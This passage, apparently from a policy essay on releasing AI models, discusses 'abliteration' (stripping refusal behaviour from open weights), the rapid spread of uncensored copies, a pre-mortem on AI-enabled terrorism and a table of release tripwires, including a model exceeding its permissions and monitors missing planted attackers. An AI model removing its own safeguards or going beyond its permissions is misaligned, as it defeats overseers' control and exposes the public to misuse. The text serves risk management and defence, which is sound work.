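One way to remove safeguards is "abliteration". During safety training, a model learns internal patterns that help it recognise harmful requests. Somebody with the weights can find and cancel those patterns, so the model stops refusing. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that people can do this with free tools, in minutes for smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, scored 97 out of 100 on Tech Against Terrorism's safety test, while a version without its safeguards scored about 3.

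Most people don't need to remove a model's safeguards themselves. In late 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories of models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. According to Enter.co, a version of a new open model without safeguards took more than 24 days on average to appear online in 2024, but now takes less than three. For one Alibaba model it took 24 hours.

If safeguards can be removed that quickly, the 62 percent of misuse by opportunists that Commey assumes they prevent on open weights looks much too high. A developer would have to discover a serious problem over the first weekend after release to have much chance of acting before a version without safeguards appeared.

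The figures don't show how much harm follows, because Tech Against Terrorism measured whether a model gave the requested information, not whether a person could act on it. A small model from 2024 also knows much less than a frontier model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) points out that open weights also allow more open research and testing, which can help people find problems sooner.

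Other companies can still make a dangerous copy of an open model harder to use. A site like Hugging Face can remove it, and a business that runs open models for paying customers can refuse to host it. The largest models need dozens of specialised chips, which many people would have to rent from such a business. An article on terrorism and open models in Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* recommends legal obligations for these hosts and pre-release tests of how well a model resists abliteration. Obligations on hosts might stop a gang that has to rent chips, but would do little to stop a hostile state with its own data centre.

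### Working backwards from an attack

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and work backwards to the choices that caused the failure. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Juelich et al., Belfer Center, 2026) uses this method to examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. It includes two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack.

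A terrorist attack counts as major here if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Some laws on frontier AI use similar thresholds. The Hugging Face attack wouldn't qualify, since no terrorist was involved and the damage was far smaller. An attack by a ransom gang that shut down a large hospital system might qualify on cost alone, if it were counted as terrorism.

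Casper told the Harvard Gazette that such an attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. The prediction is useful only if it can be proved wrong. An attack using a well-protected closed model would count against it, but after a disaster people will be tempted to say that the model used must have had poor safeguards. An independent body could prevent this by rating the safeguards of the main models now.

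He also expects an open model with the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, because open models have stayed about six months behind closed ones. That lag is consistent with the British AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months. The forecast would be easier to check if he had named a test that the open model should pass, since some open models match closed ones at finding flaws but not at exploiting them.

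Several people could have made the attack in Casper's account less likely. The developer might have left hazardous biology research in the training data, or trained the model too little to refuse disguised requests. A closed provider might have checked messages one at a time but never a user's history. With an open model, someone might have spent a few hundred dollars removing the refusals and uploaded the result, and a hosting site might have left it up.

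Casper thinks that the danger could be months or a year or two away, if it isn't here already, and that some attack will eventually happen. There is less open research on biological and chemical attacks than on cyberattacks, so he is less sure about the first two. He argues that any bad AI capability will eventually spread, which is a reason to prepare hospitals and other likely targets as well as to try to prevent attacks.

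### What to write down at release

Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "if-then commitments", in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model crosses a capability threshold, or "tripwire". A developer can use the same method for events after a release, and should write down the conditions before the launch, when acting on them would not yet lose it any customers.

Fifty deaths would be far too late a warning sign, so the record needs to include earlier signs. For the flaw-finding model, the record might look like this.

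| Sign that reopens the decision | Who watches for it | Who may act, and how |
|---|---|---|
| The model goes beyond its permissions in a test or in internal use | Monitoring staff and an embedded evaluator | Either can stop the run |
| Someone finds a jailbreak that works on most requests for exploits | The red team, and outside researchers with an address to write to | The head of safeguards blocks exploit requests, and suspends the service if the block fails |
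| A customer attacks a system without permission | The misuse team | The person on duty closes the account and warns the victim |
| The monitors catch less than half of the planted attackers | An outside tester, every month | The release committee limits the model to verified users |
| Partners find flaws much faster than anyone fixes them | The staff who report flaws to maintainers | The release committee pays for more repairs before it adds partners |
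| A comparable open-weight model appears | Staff who test each new open model | The release committee reviews which filters still help |

The warning thresholds would differ for another model, but each warning sign needs a named person and a deputy responsible for it, because a jailbreak can spread outside working hours. The person who can suspend the service shouldn't have a bonus that depends on sales. It is sensible to let one person stop a model but require two to restart it, since a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. The deployment record should give customers a way to object if a pause cuts off urgent work, such as a hospital's repairs.

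Some of these decisions begin before launch, so the developer should start the record when staff first get access to the model and update it whenever access widens. The record should also include a date for reviewing the decision even if no warning signs appear, because the monitors may have missed something.

A developer that publishes weights needs a different record, listing whom it will warn if it discovers a dangerous ability. The list should include hosting sites, the makers of affected software and, for a biology model, companies that sell synthetic DNA. The developer should ask them before publication how much notice they would need. If a DNA company needs six weeks to change its screening, and a copy of the model with its safeguards removed will be online three days after publication, the company has to start before the weights are published.
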